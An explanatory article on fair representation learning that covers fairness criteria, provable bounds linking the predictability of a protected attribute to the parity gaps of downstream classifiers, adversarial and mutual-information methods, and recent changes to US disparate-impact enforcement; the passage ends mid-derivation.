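# Measuring fair representations: quality scores, provable guarantees and the fairness of the classifiers built on them

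## What a fair representation is for and who relies on it

A fair representation is data about people that has been transformed so that a protected attribute is hard to recover. A protected attribute is a group characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that decisions should not depend on. Anyone can then use the transformed data to train a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The hope is that the classifier will treat the groups alike even if its maker did not consider fairness. Computer scientists have been building such representations since 2013. Much of the research is about how to tell whether a representation works and what can be proved about classifiers that have not been built yet.

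*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. A company holds a lot of data about its customers, such as personal details, preferences and sales records. Its leadership wants engineers, salespeople and marketers to use the data for their own predictions, and cannot foresee them all. It also has to make sure that none of the resulting decisions discriminate against a demographic group. Cleaning the data once, before anyone gets it, would take less work than having every team build a fair model from the raw data and then auditing each model.

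### Why deleting a column is not enough

Deleting the column that holds the protected attribute isn't enough to clean the data, because other columns reveal it. ZIP codes in the United States correlate with ethnicity, as Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2018), in *Provably Fair Representations*, describe redlining, in which lenders use an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or class.

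Deleting the postcode as well would not help much, because weak clues add up. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give an example in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness. When they wrote, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female, far too small to classify anyone by, but a browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose each column follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, and the group averages lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at a person's group is right 54% of the time from one such column, 69% from 25 independent columns, 84% from 100 and about 98% from 400. Accuracy rises more slowly with real columns, because they overlap in what they reveal. Still, a classifier that relied on the deleted column can usually reconstruct it from the rest and make much the same decisions, without anyone intending it.

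Removing information about a protected attribute S means cleaning every column of a person's record X. An encoder is a function f that turns X into a new record Z = f(X), called the representation, which is released in place of X. Z should carry as little information about S as possible and as much as possible about everything else. An encoder that gave everyone the same record would be perfectly fair but useless.

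### Who does what

McNamara and colleagues divide the work among three parties. A data producer makes and releases the representation, a data consumer (their term is "data user") trains a classifier on it, and a regulator oversees the arrangement. In their example, the producer is a credit bureau, the consumer is a bank and the regulator is a government authority. In the company above, the leadership is the regulator, one designated team is the producer and the other teams are the consumers. The Stanford AI Lab suggests that a community organizer might also be a producer.

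The producer needs X and S but not Y, the true label in the consumer's task, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Often it could not get Y anyway, because the bank's loan records are confidential. The bank receives Z, adds its own Y, and never sees X or S. The producer should give the regulator figures on how unfair any decision made from Z can be, and give the bank figures on how much usefulness was lost in the cleaning.

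Fair representations are for data consumers whom the regulator does not trust. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers third parties with unknown objectives. Such a consumer may be adversarial and want to discriminate, or indifferent and care only about accuracy. If the regulator trusted a bank, it would do better to give the bank all the data, including S, and let it build a fair classifier directly. In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) showed that cleaned data never allow a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the original data, and can force a worse one. They call the difference the cost of mistrust. This cost is zero when the encoder merges only people who would have received the same decision anyway.

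The loss in utility from using a fair representation also depends on how many consumers share it. Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, studied a publisher, such as a data broker, that serves many advertisers. To hide group membership, the broker must give people from different groups the same released record, and every advertiser then has to treat those people identically. With one advertiser, the broker can merge people whom that advertiser would want to treat alike anyway. With ten advertisers who sort people into yes and no on unrelated grounds, there are 1,024 possible patterns of right answers, and people who match on all ten are hard to find. In their deliberately simple model, the added loss from secrecy grows exponentially with the number of consumers, while the loss from fairness itself grows only linearly. This is a problem because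 serving many consumers was the reason for having a representation. They propose leaving some group information in the data but arranging it so that fair choices are also the most profitable ones. A newcomer with different aims could still use such data unfairly.

### What counts as treating groups alike

Suppose a bank considers 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which here means they would repay. The base rate is therefore 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

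Now let the bank approve 56 people in group A and 44 in group B. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, here 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. With Ŷ for the decision, the formula is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|.

Equalized odds, unlike parity, takes the true labels into account. It requires both groups to have the same true-positive rate (the share of would-be repayers whom the bank approves) and the same false-positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves). Suppose the 56 approvals in group A went to 48 of the 60 repayers and 8 of the 40 defaulters, and the 44 in group B went to 32 of the 40 repayers and 12 of the 60 defaulters. Both true-positive rates are then 0.8 and both false-positive rates are 0.2, so the bank satisfies equalized odds exactly even though its parity gap is 0.12.

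The bank could close the gap in approval rates by refusing six more repayers in group A and approving six more defaulters in group B. The true-positive rates would then be 0.7 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and the false-positive rates 0.2 and 0.3. A bank with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, a gap of 0.2, so parity reduces accuracy when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019) quantified this trade-off in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

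Neither criterion fully captures fairness. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company satisfies parity, but the carelessly chosen hires build up a bad record for their group. Equalized odds uses the true label as a measure of merit, which doesn't help when the label itself reflects past injustice. The parity gap can also be small despite a large relative difference when approval rates are low. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 0.5% of another, the gap is only 0.015, but members of the first group are four times as likely to get a loan.

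Most work on fair representations nevertheless uses the parity gap. Barocas and colleagues attribute the criterion's general popularity partly to its mathematical convenience. Work on fair representations also uses it because a producer who does not know the consumer's task has no labels to check equalized odds.

### The datasets

Four collections of records turn up again and again in the experiments.

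- Adult comes from US census data; the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex.
- COMPAS, which shares its name with a risk-scoring tool used in US courts, holds records that the news organization ProPublica gathered in Broward County, Florida; the task is to predict whether a person reoffends within two years, and the protected attribute is ethnicity.
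- Heritage Health contains patients' medical records, with age as the protected attribute and a health outcome to predict.
- ACSIncome repeats Adult's income task on newer data from the American Community Survey, with sex or race as the protected attribute.

Base rates differ in the real data as well. In the training data that McNamara and colleagues drew from Adult, 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women have the high income, so a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 0.197. In COMPAS the rates of reoffending are 58.7% for African-Americans and 43.9% for everyone else. (There the "positive" label is the bad outcome.)

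Results under the same dataset name are not always comparable. The earliest experiments on Heritage Health split patients at age 65 and predicted whether they would spend any days in hospital that year. Pouget and colleagues split them at 60 and predict whether a patient's Charlson index, a score for accompanying illnesses, is above zero. Datasets also differ in how much unfairness there is to remove. When Pouget and colleagues trained classifiers on the raw data without taking steps to make them fair, the parity gap was 0.358 on their Heritage Health task and 0.065 on Californian incomes.

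### The first method: prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) built the first system of this kind in *Learning Fair Representations*. In their setup, which they took from earlier theoretical work by Cynthia Dwork and others, an "impartial party" makes the representation and a "vendor" may use only that representation. The earlier scheme needed someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues learned both the mapping and a restricted form of the similarity measure from examples.

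Their encoder compares each person with a small set of prototypes, which are invented records v₁, v₂ and so on, in the same format as the real ones. It assigns person x to prototype k with probability

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)),

where d is a distance that gives each column its own weight. Someone at distances 1, 2 and 3 from three prototypes gets the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts the weights so as to minimize a weighted sum of three penalties. One is for losing information, measured by how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original record. Another is for wrong predictions on a known task. The fairness penalty adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the groups' average probabilities of landing there:

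Σₖ |P(Z = k | S = 1) − P(Z = k | S = 0)|.

In a representation with three values, group 0 might take them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and group 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the groups, 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the largest single difference is 0.3. On the Adult dataset, Zemel and colleagues reduced the largest difference to 0.0027. They tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes, and more prototypes improved accuracy but worsened fairness, according to *Learning Fair Representation*, a University of Waterloo course presentation.

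They tested the method on Adult, Heritage Health and 1,000 German credit records, against ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods. It reached very low parity gaps at fairly high accuracy on all three datasets. It also did best on consistency, which measures how closely a person's prediction matches those for the most similar people in the data. To see whether the representation would serve a second vendor, they removed age from Adult, trained the encoder with income as the known task, and then used a linear predictor to predict age from the representation. Compared with a prediction from the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap by more than 97%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one extra task on one dataset.

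They also trained a linear predictor to guess the protected attribute, and its accuracy fell a long way towards 0.5, which they treated as the floor. That floor is doubtful for the Adult dataset, because about 67% of the people in it are men, so a predictor that always answers "male" is right about two-thirds of the time without using the representation. Balanced accuracy, the average of a predictor's accuracy on each group, removes this problem because always answering "male" scores 0.5.

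A larger gap in the argument is that the fairness penalty compares only averages. Zemel and colleagues say that their parity result follows from using a linear classifier. If the vendor receives each person's full list of probabilities, the groups can have equal averages and still differ greatly. With two prototypes, for example, everyone in group 0 could have the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of group 1 has (1, 0) and the other half has (0, 1). The averages are equal, so the penalty is zero, but each person's probabilities reveal their group. A vendor who approves people with a first number above 0.75 would approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

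### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A representation Z can be judged by whether someone can recover the protected attribute from it, how unfair a classifier trained on it could be at worst, and how unfair the classifiers that people do train on it are. The same representation can look bad by one of these criteria and fine by another.

The three-valued example, with groups of equal size, shows this. The best guesser answers "group 0" on seeing the first value and "group 1" on seeing the third, guesses at random on the middle one, and is right 65% of the time. The most unfair classifier approves exactly the people with the first value, which is 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a gap of 0.3. (McNamara and colleagues proved a bound that relates the 65% to the 0.3.) But a consumer whose task happens to single out the middle value approves 30% of each group, so the gap is zero.

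The same thing happens with real data. Cerrato and colleagues distinguish "fair allocation", where decisions are even across groups, from "invariant representations", where the attribute has been removed. They found that some methods achieved fair allocation even though an automated search for good predictors could still recover the attribute. The prototype method was one of these, at least in the AIF360 software library's version, which outputs continuous numbers instead of assigning people to prototypes at random. They attribute the fair decisions to poor prediction, because when the attribute and the true label are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label badly also tends to treat the groups alike.

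Fair results from one trained classifier are therefore poor evidence that the next one will be fair. McNamara and colleagues add that a consumer who cares only about accuracy may have a perverse incentive to test the representation with a weak learner, so that it passes as fair.

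## The bound linking predictability of group membership to unfairness

To cover classifiers that nobody has built yet, the data producer needs a bound that follows from the representation alone. Such a bound exists, and it depends only on how often the best possible guesser could identify a person's group from Z.

### Deriving the bound

If a downstream classifier approves all people whose Z falls in a set A, and only them, its approval rates for groups 0 and 1 are P₀(A) and P₁(A), the shares of each group whose Z falls in A. The demographic parity gap is therefore |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|.

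The total variation distance (TV) between the groups' representations is the largest value this difference can take over all possible sets:

TV = max over A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|.

The classifier's set is one of the candidates, so the classifier's gap is at most TV. This bound holds regardless of the classifier's task, its training data or its maker's motives.

To find the worst set, consider each value z separately. Including z in A adds P₀(z) − P₁(z) to the difference. The difference is therefore largest when A contains every value that is more common in group 0 and no value that is more common in group 1. A classifier that approves exactly those people has a gap equal to TV, which means that nobody can prove a lower bound. The same reasoning gives a formula that is easier to compute:

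TV = ½ Σ |P₀(z) − P₁(z)|, summed over all values z.

Randomizing its decisions does not help a classifier exceed the bound. Approving people at z with a probability between 0 and 1 only shrinks that value's contribution.

Now consider an adversary that guesses "group 1" when Z falls in a set B and "group 0" otherwise. It is right about a share P₁(B) of group 1 and a share 1 − P₀(B) of group 0. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

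½ [P₁(B) + 1 − P₀(B)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(B) − P₀(B)].

The optimal adversary chooses B to make the last bracket as large as possible, and the largest possible value is TV. Its balanced accuracy, BA\*, is therefore ½ + ½ TV. Rearranging gives the full result:

parity gap of any downstream classifier ≤ TV = 2 BA\* − 1.

McNamara and colleagues proved this in terms of the balanced error rate, which is one minus the balanced accuracy. They also identified a classifier that reaches the bound. It approves a person when the probability of group 1, given Z, is at least as high as group 1's share of the population, which is often not one half. In the Adult data, for example, a value of Z at which 60% of people are men is evidence that a person is a woman, because 60% is below men's share of the data. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, use the equivalence as a definition. They call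 a representation α-fair if the total variation distance is at most α, which is the same as an optimal balanced accuracy of at most ½ + α/2.

The proof assumes that the decision uses no information about the person except Z. If a bank combines Z with its own files, which contain first names, the unfairness of its decisions can exceed the bound. The proof also assumes that the people the consumer judges come from the same population as those for whom the producer computed the distance. The bound still holds if Z is processed further, because any classifier trained on the processed version is also a classifier on Z.

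### The bound in the three-value example

In the three-value example, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30. The best guesser's 65% is the optimal balanced accuracy, and 2 × 0.65 − 1 is also 0.30. With only three values, we can check every classifier that accepts some values and refuses others.

| Values accepted | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted | Parity gap | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
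| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| First and third | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Second and third | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.625 |

The largest gap is 0.30, and four classifiers reach it, including the one that accepts only the third value. The fairness penalty in the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues is exactly twice the distance, so reducing the penalty to zero would guarantee parity for every classifier, provided that the consumer receives one randomly drawn prototype per person and not the whole list of probabilities.

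### Disparate impact and the 80% rule

US employment law has traditionally compared groups by a ratio. Under the 80% rule, a selection process has disparate impact if the minority's success rate is no more than 80% of the majority's. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and a parity gap of 0.15.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, imagined an auditor who must check an employer's algorithm with access only to the data. The auditor wants to know whether any classifier trained on the data could break the rule. The paper's theorem connects the answer to the balanced error rate.

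Let β be the share of the minority that a classifier selects. If the classifier breaks the rule, it selects at least β/0.8 = 1.25β of the majority, so its parity gap is at least 0.25β. Now use its decisions as guesses about group membership, with "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone rejected. The balanced error rate of these guesses is one half minus half the gap, which is at most

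½ − β/8.

A classifier with disparate impact thus yields a predictor of the protected attribute with an error at or below this threshold. Conversely, if a predictor's error is that low, an employer who selects everyone it labels "majority" breaks the rule. Here β is now the share of the minority that the employer selects.

In the three-value example, the classifier that accepts only the third value selects 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.4. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.475, and the optimal adversary's error of 0.35 is far below it. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) gives the exact relation for a single classifier. The ratio equals β divided by the sum of β and the gap between the selection rates, which here is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

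A classifier that selects a share β of the minority cannot break the 80% rule if the total variation distance is below β/4, which is a simpler way to state the theorem. To have this guarantee, a consumer who selects half the minority needs a distance below 0.125, and one who selects 2% needs a distance below 0.005. The three-value representation has a distance of 0.30, so β would have to exceed 1.2. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for this representation at any selection rate.

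The bound's weak point is that β is a property of the classifier, and the auditor has to estimate it from the data. Feldman and colleagues noted that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and hiring few of them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect. A consumer with a different task causes the same difficulty without any manipulation. Suppose all of group 0 and 99% of group 1 have Z = a, and the other 1% of group 1 have Z = b. The smallest possible balanced error rate is 0.495. An auditor who estimates β at 0.25 gets a threshold of 0.469 and passes the data. But a consumer who accepts only people with Z = b takes 1% of group 1 and nobody from group 0, so the ratio of acceptance rates is zero.

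Feldman and colleagues tested their procedure on the Adult data, the German credit records and 118 firefighters' results from a disputed promotion exam. They trained predictors of the protected attribute, compared their error with the threshold, and then trained three common types of classifier on the real task. Almost none of the data that passed the test led to disparate impact, and the few exceptions were very close to the threshold, probably because of errors in estimating β. Whenever data failed, at least one classifier had a ratio close to or below 0.8. None of these classifiers was designed to discriminate, so the experiment only weakly tested a claim about all classifiers.

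They also proposed a repair, which replaces each person's score with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Full repair lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72% on the income task, and from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on the German credit data.

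The repair treats each column separately, so it can miss information about group membership that only appears when columns are combined. Suppose two yes/no columns are each "yes" for half of each group, but always agree in group 0 and always disagree in group 1. The repair changes nothing, because each column has the same distribution in both groups, but anyone who compares the two columns can tell which group a person is in.

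### The 80% rule in US enforcement today

The 80% rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Failing the rule has never been enough for an employer to lose a case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes a smaller disparity.

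Federal agencies have been abandoning this approach since 2025. That December, the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. In June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. It argued that only practices with no plausible connection to the job should create liability. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

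The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the Guidelines. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Before any final rule had appeared, the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected one in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could keep using the Guidelines.

Title VII still prohibits disparate impact, and it covers AI hiring tools like any other selection procedure, as the National Law Review pointed out in the spring of 2026. Workers can therefore still sue, but a ratio below 0.8 is now much less likely to get a federal agency involved. Former agency leaders have attacked the June opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

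The opinion may also be a problem for fair representations. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An encoder trained to hide race might fit that description. Feldman and colleagues had already noticed a similar circularity in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' exam because of their racial pattern, and the Supreme Court held that doing so was itself discrimination.

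### Guarantees for ratios and for individuals

McNamara and colleagues found that, to bound the ratio for every classifier, a producer must control η, the highest probability of belonging to group 1 given any single value of Z. Controlling the balanced error rate is not enough, as the example with Z = b shows. When the groups are equally large, the rate for group 0 divided by the rate for group 1 can fall to (1 − η)/η and no lower. When they are not, the lower bound is (1 − η)/η times the size of group 1 divided by the size of group 0. In the three-value example, the third value gives the highest probability, so η = 0.5/0.7 = 5/7 and the lowest ratio is (2/7)/(5/7) = 0.4, as in the table.

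The ratio stays at 0.8 or above for every classifier only if neither of two equally large groups makes up more than about 55.6% of the people at any value of Z. This requirement is strict, and it is hard to check because even a value that few people have can violate it.

They offered a second bound on the parity gap as well, because errors in estimated probabilities can push the optimal adversary's guesses across the cut-off. It uses conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known, measured in bits. With H for this entropy and h⁻¹ for the function that converts an entropy back into a probability between 0 and ½, the bound is

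gap ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(H) / (share of the larger group).

In the three-value example, H is 0.904 bits, h⁻¹(H) is 0.320 and the bound is 1 − 0.320/0.5 = 0.36, somewhat looser than the exact value of 0.30. The bound gets much looser when the groups differ in size. In the Adult data, even a representation that reveals nothing about sex gets a bound of 1 − 0.329/0.671 = 0.51. Reweighting the data so that both groups count equally fixes this, since the total variation distance does not depend on the groups' sizes.

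Their guarantee for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions, works differently. Suppose a rule for the original data obeys the principle, so that two people's chances of approval never differ by more than the distance between their records. Suppose also that the encoder outputs records in the original format and moves at most a share δ of people by more than a small distance ε. If a consumer applies the old rule to the new records, then for at least a share 1 − 2δ of random pairs, the difference in their chances is at most their original distance plus 2ε. The proof adds up two small movements, one for each person. With δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee covers at least 94% of pairs, and the difference in their chances can exceed their original distance by at most 0.1.

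This guarantee is much weaker than the parity bound because it shows only that a consumer could use the cleaned data in a way that is fair to individuals, whereas the parity bound limits what any consumer can do. The two aims also conflict in practice. When McNamara and colleagues put more weight on hiding the protected attribute in the Adult and COMPAS datasets, their estimates of the worst parity gap and the worst ratio improved, but more people's records moved far from their original values.

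### Training against an adversary

The parity bound suggests a way to build an encoder: train it to make the optimal adversary's score as low as possible. Madras and colleagues did this with a system called LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations). It has four neural networks. The encoder produces Z, a classifier predicts a known label from Z, a decoder tries to reconstruct the original record, and an adversary tries to guess S from Z. Training uses a weighted sum:

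a × prediction error + b × reconstruction error + c × adversary's score.

Each round of training first updates the encoder, classifier and decoder by one step to lower the sum, with the adversary fixed, and then updates the adversary by one step to raise it. A larger c gives more weight to fairness.

The adversary's score is one minus the sum of its average errors on the two groups. If it makes definite guesses, this score equals 2 BA − 1, the quantity in the bound. Gradient-based training needs smooth outputs, so the adversary instead gives a number between 0 and 1. In the theory, this number is the probability that the adversary guesses group 1.

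Earlier adversarial systems used cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which weights every person equally. In data with many more men than women, an adversary trained this way can favor predicting "male" and fail to learn patterns that would raise its balanced accuracy. Averaging the loss within each group before combining the groups avoids this. On the Adult data, the group-averaged score gave better accuracy than cross-entropy when the parity gap was small. The results were less consistent elsewhere, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

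The adversary also needs access to Z itself, because an adversary given only the known classifier's decisions could measure only that classifier's unfairness, and the next consumer will train a different one. Madras and colleagues tested this on Heritage Health, with patients split at age 70. They trained encoders with the Charlson index as the known label, froze them, and trained new classifiers to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Here they dropped the prediction error from LAFTR's training and kept the reconstruction error, because otherwise the adversary removes everything that isn't needed to predict the known label.

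LAFTR's representation gave the fairest classifiers on seven of the ten new tasks. Unfairness here means the gap in false-positive rates plus the gap in false-negative rates, so it runs from 0 to 2. With LAFTR, it was about 20% lower on average than for classifiers trained on the raw data. It fell from 0.419 to 0.199 on one task, but only from 0.510 to 0.439 on another, which is still large. An adversary given only decisions and labels did no better than an ordinary fairness penalty.

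A newly trained network correctly predicted the age group from LAFTR's representation 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for always predicting the larger group. The bound requires balanced accuracy, so this small gap in plain accuracy does not guarantee that unfairness is low.

### Equalized odds and more than two groups

For equalized odds, the same proof works separately for each true label. The total variation distance between the two groups' representations limits the gap in true-positive rates when measured among people who would repay, and the gap in false-positive rates when measured among people who would default. In LAFTR's version, the adversary receives the label along with Z, and its score averages the errors within each of the four combinations of group and label.

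To illustrate this with the three-value representation, suppose nobody with the first value would repay a loan, half of those with the second would, and everyone with the third would. The base rates are then 0.35 in group 0 and 0.65 in group 1. Among repayers, 0.20/0.35 = 57% of group 0 and 0.50/0.65 = 77% of group 1 have the third value, so the true-positive rates can differ by at most 0.20. The false-positive rates can also differ by at most 0.20. A lender who approves only people with the third value has a parity gap of 0.30, a true-positive gap of 0.20 and no false-positive gap.

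Unlike the parity bound, this one requires the labels of the consumer's task, which the producer usually lacks. The parity bound can't replace it because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a perfectly fair representation still allows the greatest possible violation of equalized odds. Suppose the representation Z is "heads" for half of each group and "tails" for the other half. In group 0, people with heads repay their loans and people with tails don't, while in group 1 the reverse is true. Z is independent of group membership, but a bank that approves only people with heads accepts every repayer in group 0 and none in group 1.

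With more than two groups, the producer can compute the distance for every pair, and the largest distance limits the gap between any two groups. Feldman and colleagues compared each group only with a default group, usually the majority. That requires fewer comparisons but gives a looser guarantee, because two groups that are each within 0.1 of the majority can be 0.2 apart. To handle race and sex together, they treated each combination as its own group. On the Adult data, this joint repair reduced accuracy only slightly more than repairing for whichever single attribute lowered it more, though they suspected that the large dataset helped.

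A single accuracy figure for all the groups together can mislead. If there are ten groups, and one always has Z = a while the other nine always have Z = b, the best guesser's accuracy, averaged over the groups, is only 20%, against 10% for blind guessing. Yet a classifier that accepts only people with Z = a accepts everyone in the first group and nobody in the other nine.

### When a trained adversary replaces the optimal one

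The optimal adversary is easy to find in the three-value example because the probabilities are known. With real data the probabilities are unknown, so the producer trains an adversary and uses its balanced accuracy in place of the optimal adversary's. Even without sampling error, a trained adversary can at best match the optimal one. A consumer could use the trained adversary's guesses as decisions, so some classifier is at least as unfair as its score indicates, but others could be more unfair.

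Madras and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their guarantee holds "in the limit of adversarial training" and that a weak adversary leads the producer to underestimate the danger. Feldman and colleagues likewise assume an optimal predictor when they certify data. Later tests recovered protected attributes that the original adversaries had missed. Using a finite sample adds further error.

The error can be large, as it is for the two yes/no columns that agree in group 0 and disagree in group 1. An adversary that can only draw a straight line between the four combinations gets at most three of them right, a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The producer would then report that no classifier's parity gap can exceed 0.5. But a consumer who approves people whose columns agree would accept all of group 0 and none of group 1, a parity gap of 1.

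## Mutual information as a fairness score

A data producer who can't find the optimal adversary can instead try to limit the mutual information between the representation Z and the protected attribute S. Mutual information measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, and it is zero only when the two are independent. It is easier to use in training than the total variation distance because it splits into parts that a producer can bound separately, and it works for any number of groups. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, a theory paper from 2025, defines bounded parity as a cap on this mutual information.

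### From information to the parity gap

For a representation with separate values, the mutual information is

I(Z; S) = Σ P(z, s) ln [P(z | s) / P(z)], summed over all values z and groups s.

The ratio compares how common a value is in a person's own group with how common it is in the whole population. In the three-value example, the first value has a probability of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.35 overall, so a member of group 0 with that value contributes ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.357. The second value contributes nothing, and the third contributes ln(0.2/0.35) = −0.560. The average for group 0 is

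0.5 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.560) = 0.066.

Group 1 has the same average by symmetry, so the mutual information is 0.066 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) With two equally large groups, the maximum is ln 2 = 0.693 nats, reached when Z reveals everyone's group.

Each group's average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the group's distribution lies from that of the whole population. Pinsker's inequality states that this divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance between the two distributions. When the groups are equally large, the population's distribution lies halfway between theirs, at a distance of TV/2 from each. Both divergences are therefore at least 2 × (TV/2)² = TV²/2, and so is their average:

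I(Z; S) ≥ TV²/2, which means that TV ≤ √(2 I(Z; S)).

The demographic parity gap of any downstream classifier is at most TV, and therefore at most √(2 I(Z; S)). In the example, this bound is √(2 × 0.0664) = 0.36, and the largest possible gap is 0.30.

Researchers used mutual information in work on fair representations before anyone had proved a link between it and parity gaps. They often justified this with the data processing inequality, under which processing a representation Z cannot add information about the sensitive attribute S. But *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) points out that the inequality alone implies nothing about the size of a parity gap.

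The conditional-entropy bound of McNamara and colleagues gave the same 0.36, because I(Z; S) is the uncertainty about S before seeing Z minus the conditional entropy. For groups of equal size, no bound that depends only on I(Z; S) can be lower, because a two-value representation with almost exactly the same information as the three-value one has a worst gap of 0.36. Group 0 takes its two values with probabilities 0.68 and 0.32, and group 1 with 0.32 and 0.68.

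The bound is much looser when the information is concentrated in a few people. Suppose Z reveals which group 1% of people belong to and nothing about the rest. The worst gap is 0.01, but the bound is 0.12. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a gap ten times smaller also requires a hundred times less mutual information. A guarantee that the gap is at most 0.1 requires mutual information of at most 0.005 nats, and a guarantee of 0.01 requires at most 0.00005 nats.

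### Unequal groups

If group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the same steps give

TV ≤ √(I(Z; S) / (2π(1 − π))).

In the Adult data, where about a third of the people are women, the bound is about 1.5 times the square root of the mutual information.

Gupta and colleagues proved a bound of this kind with a refinement of Pinsker's inequality. With Δ for the parity gap of any classifier that uses only Z, their theorem is

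I(Z; S) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ),

where f(V) is the larger of ln[(2 + V)/(2 − V)] − 2V/(2 + V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288. For small V, f(V) is close to V²/2.

The theorem is correct, but the gap it guarantees is about twice as large as it needs to be. V is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which is twice the total variation distance. The proof bounds the gap by V, but the gap is at most V/2. The following cases with equal groups show the difference.

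| Representation | Information (nats) | True worst gap | √(2 I) | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values | 0.066 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Two values, 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.066 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Reveals the group of 30% of people | 0.208 | 0.30 | 0.64 | none (above 1) |
| Reveals the group of 1% of people | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For more than two groups, the bound is I(Z; S) ≥ f(αΔ), where α is the smallest group's share of the population. When that share is small, a guarantee requires very low mutual information. If it is 5%, guaranteeing a gap Δ of at most 0.1 requires I(Z; S) to be at most 0.0000125 nats.

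### Why the direction of a bound matters

With real data the producer doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate the information. The easiest way is to train a predictor of S and measure its cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the true group a low probability. No predictor's cross-entropy can be lower than the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known. Therefore

I(Z; S) ≥ (uncertainty about S) − (the predictor's cross-entropy).

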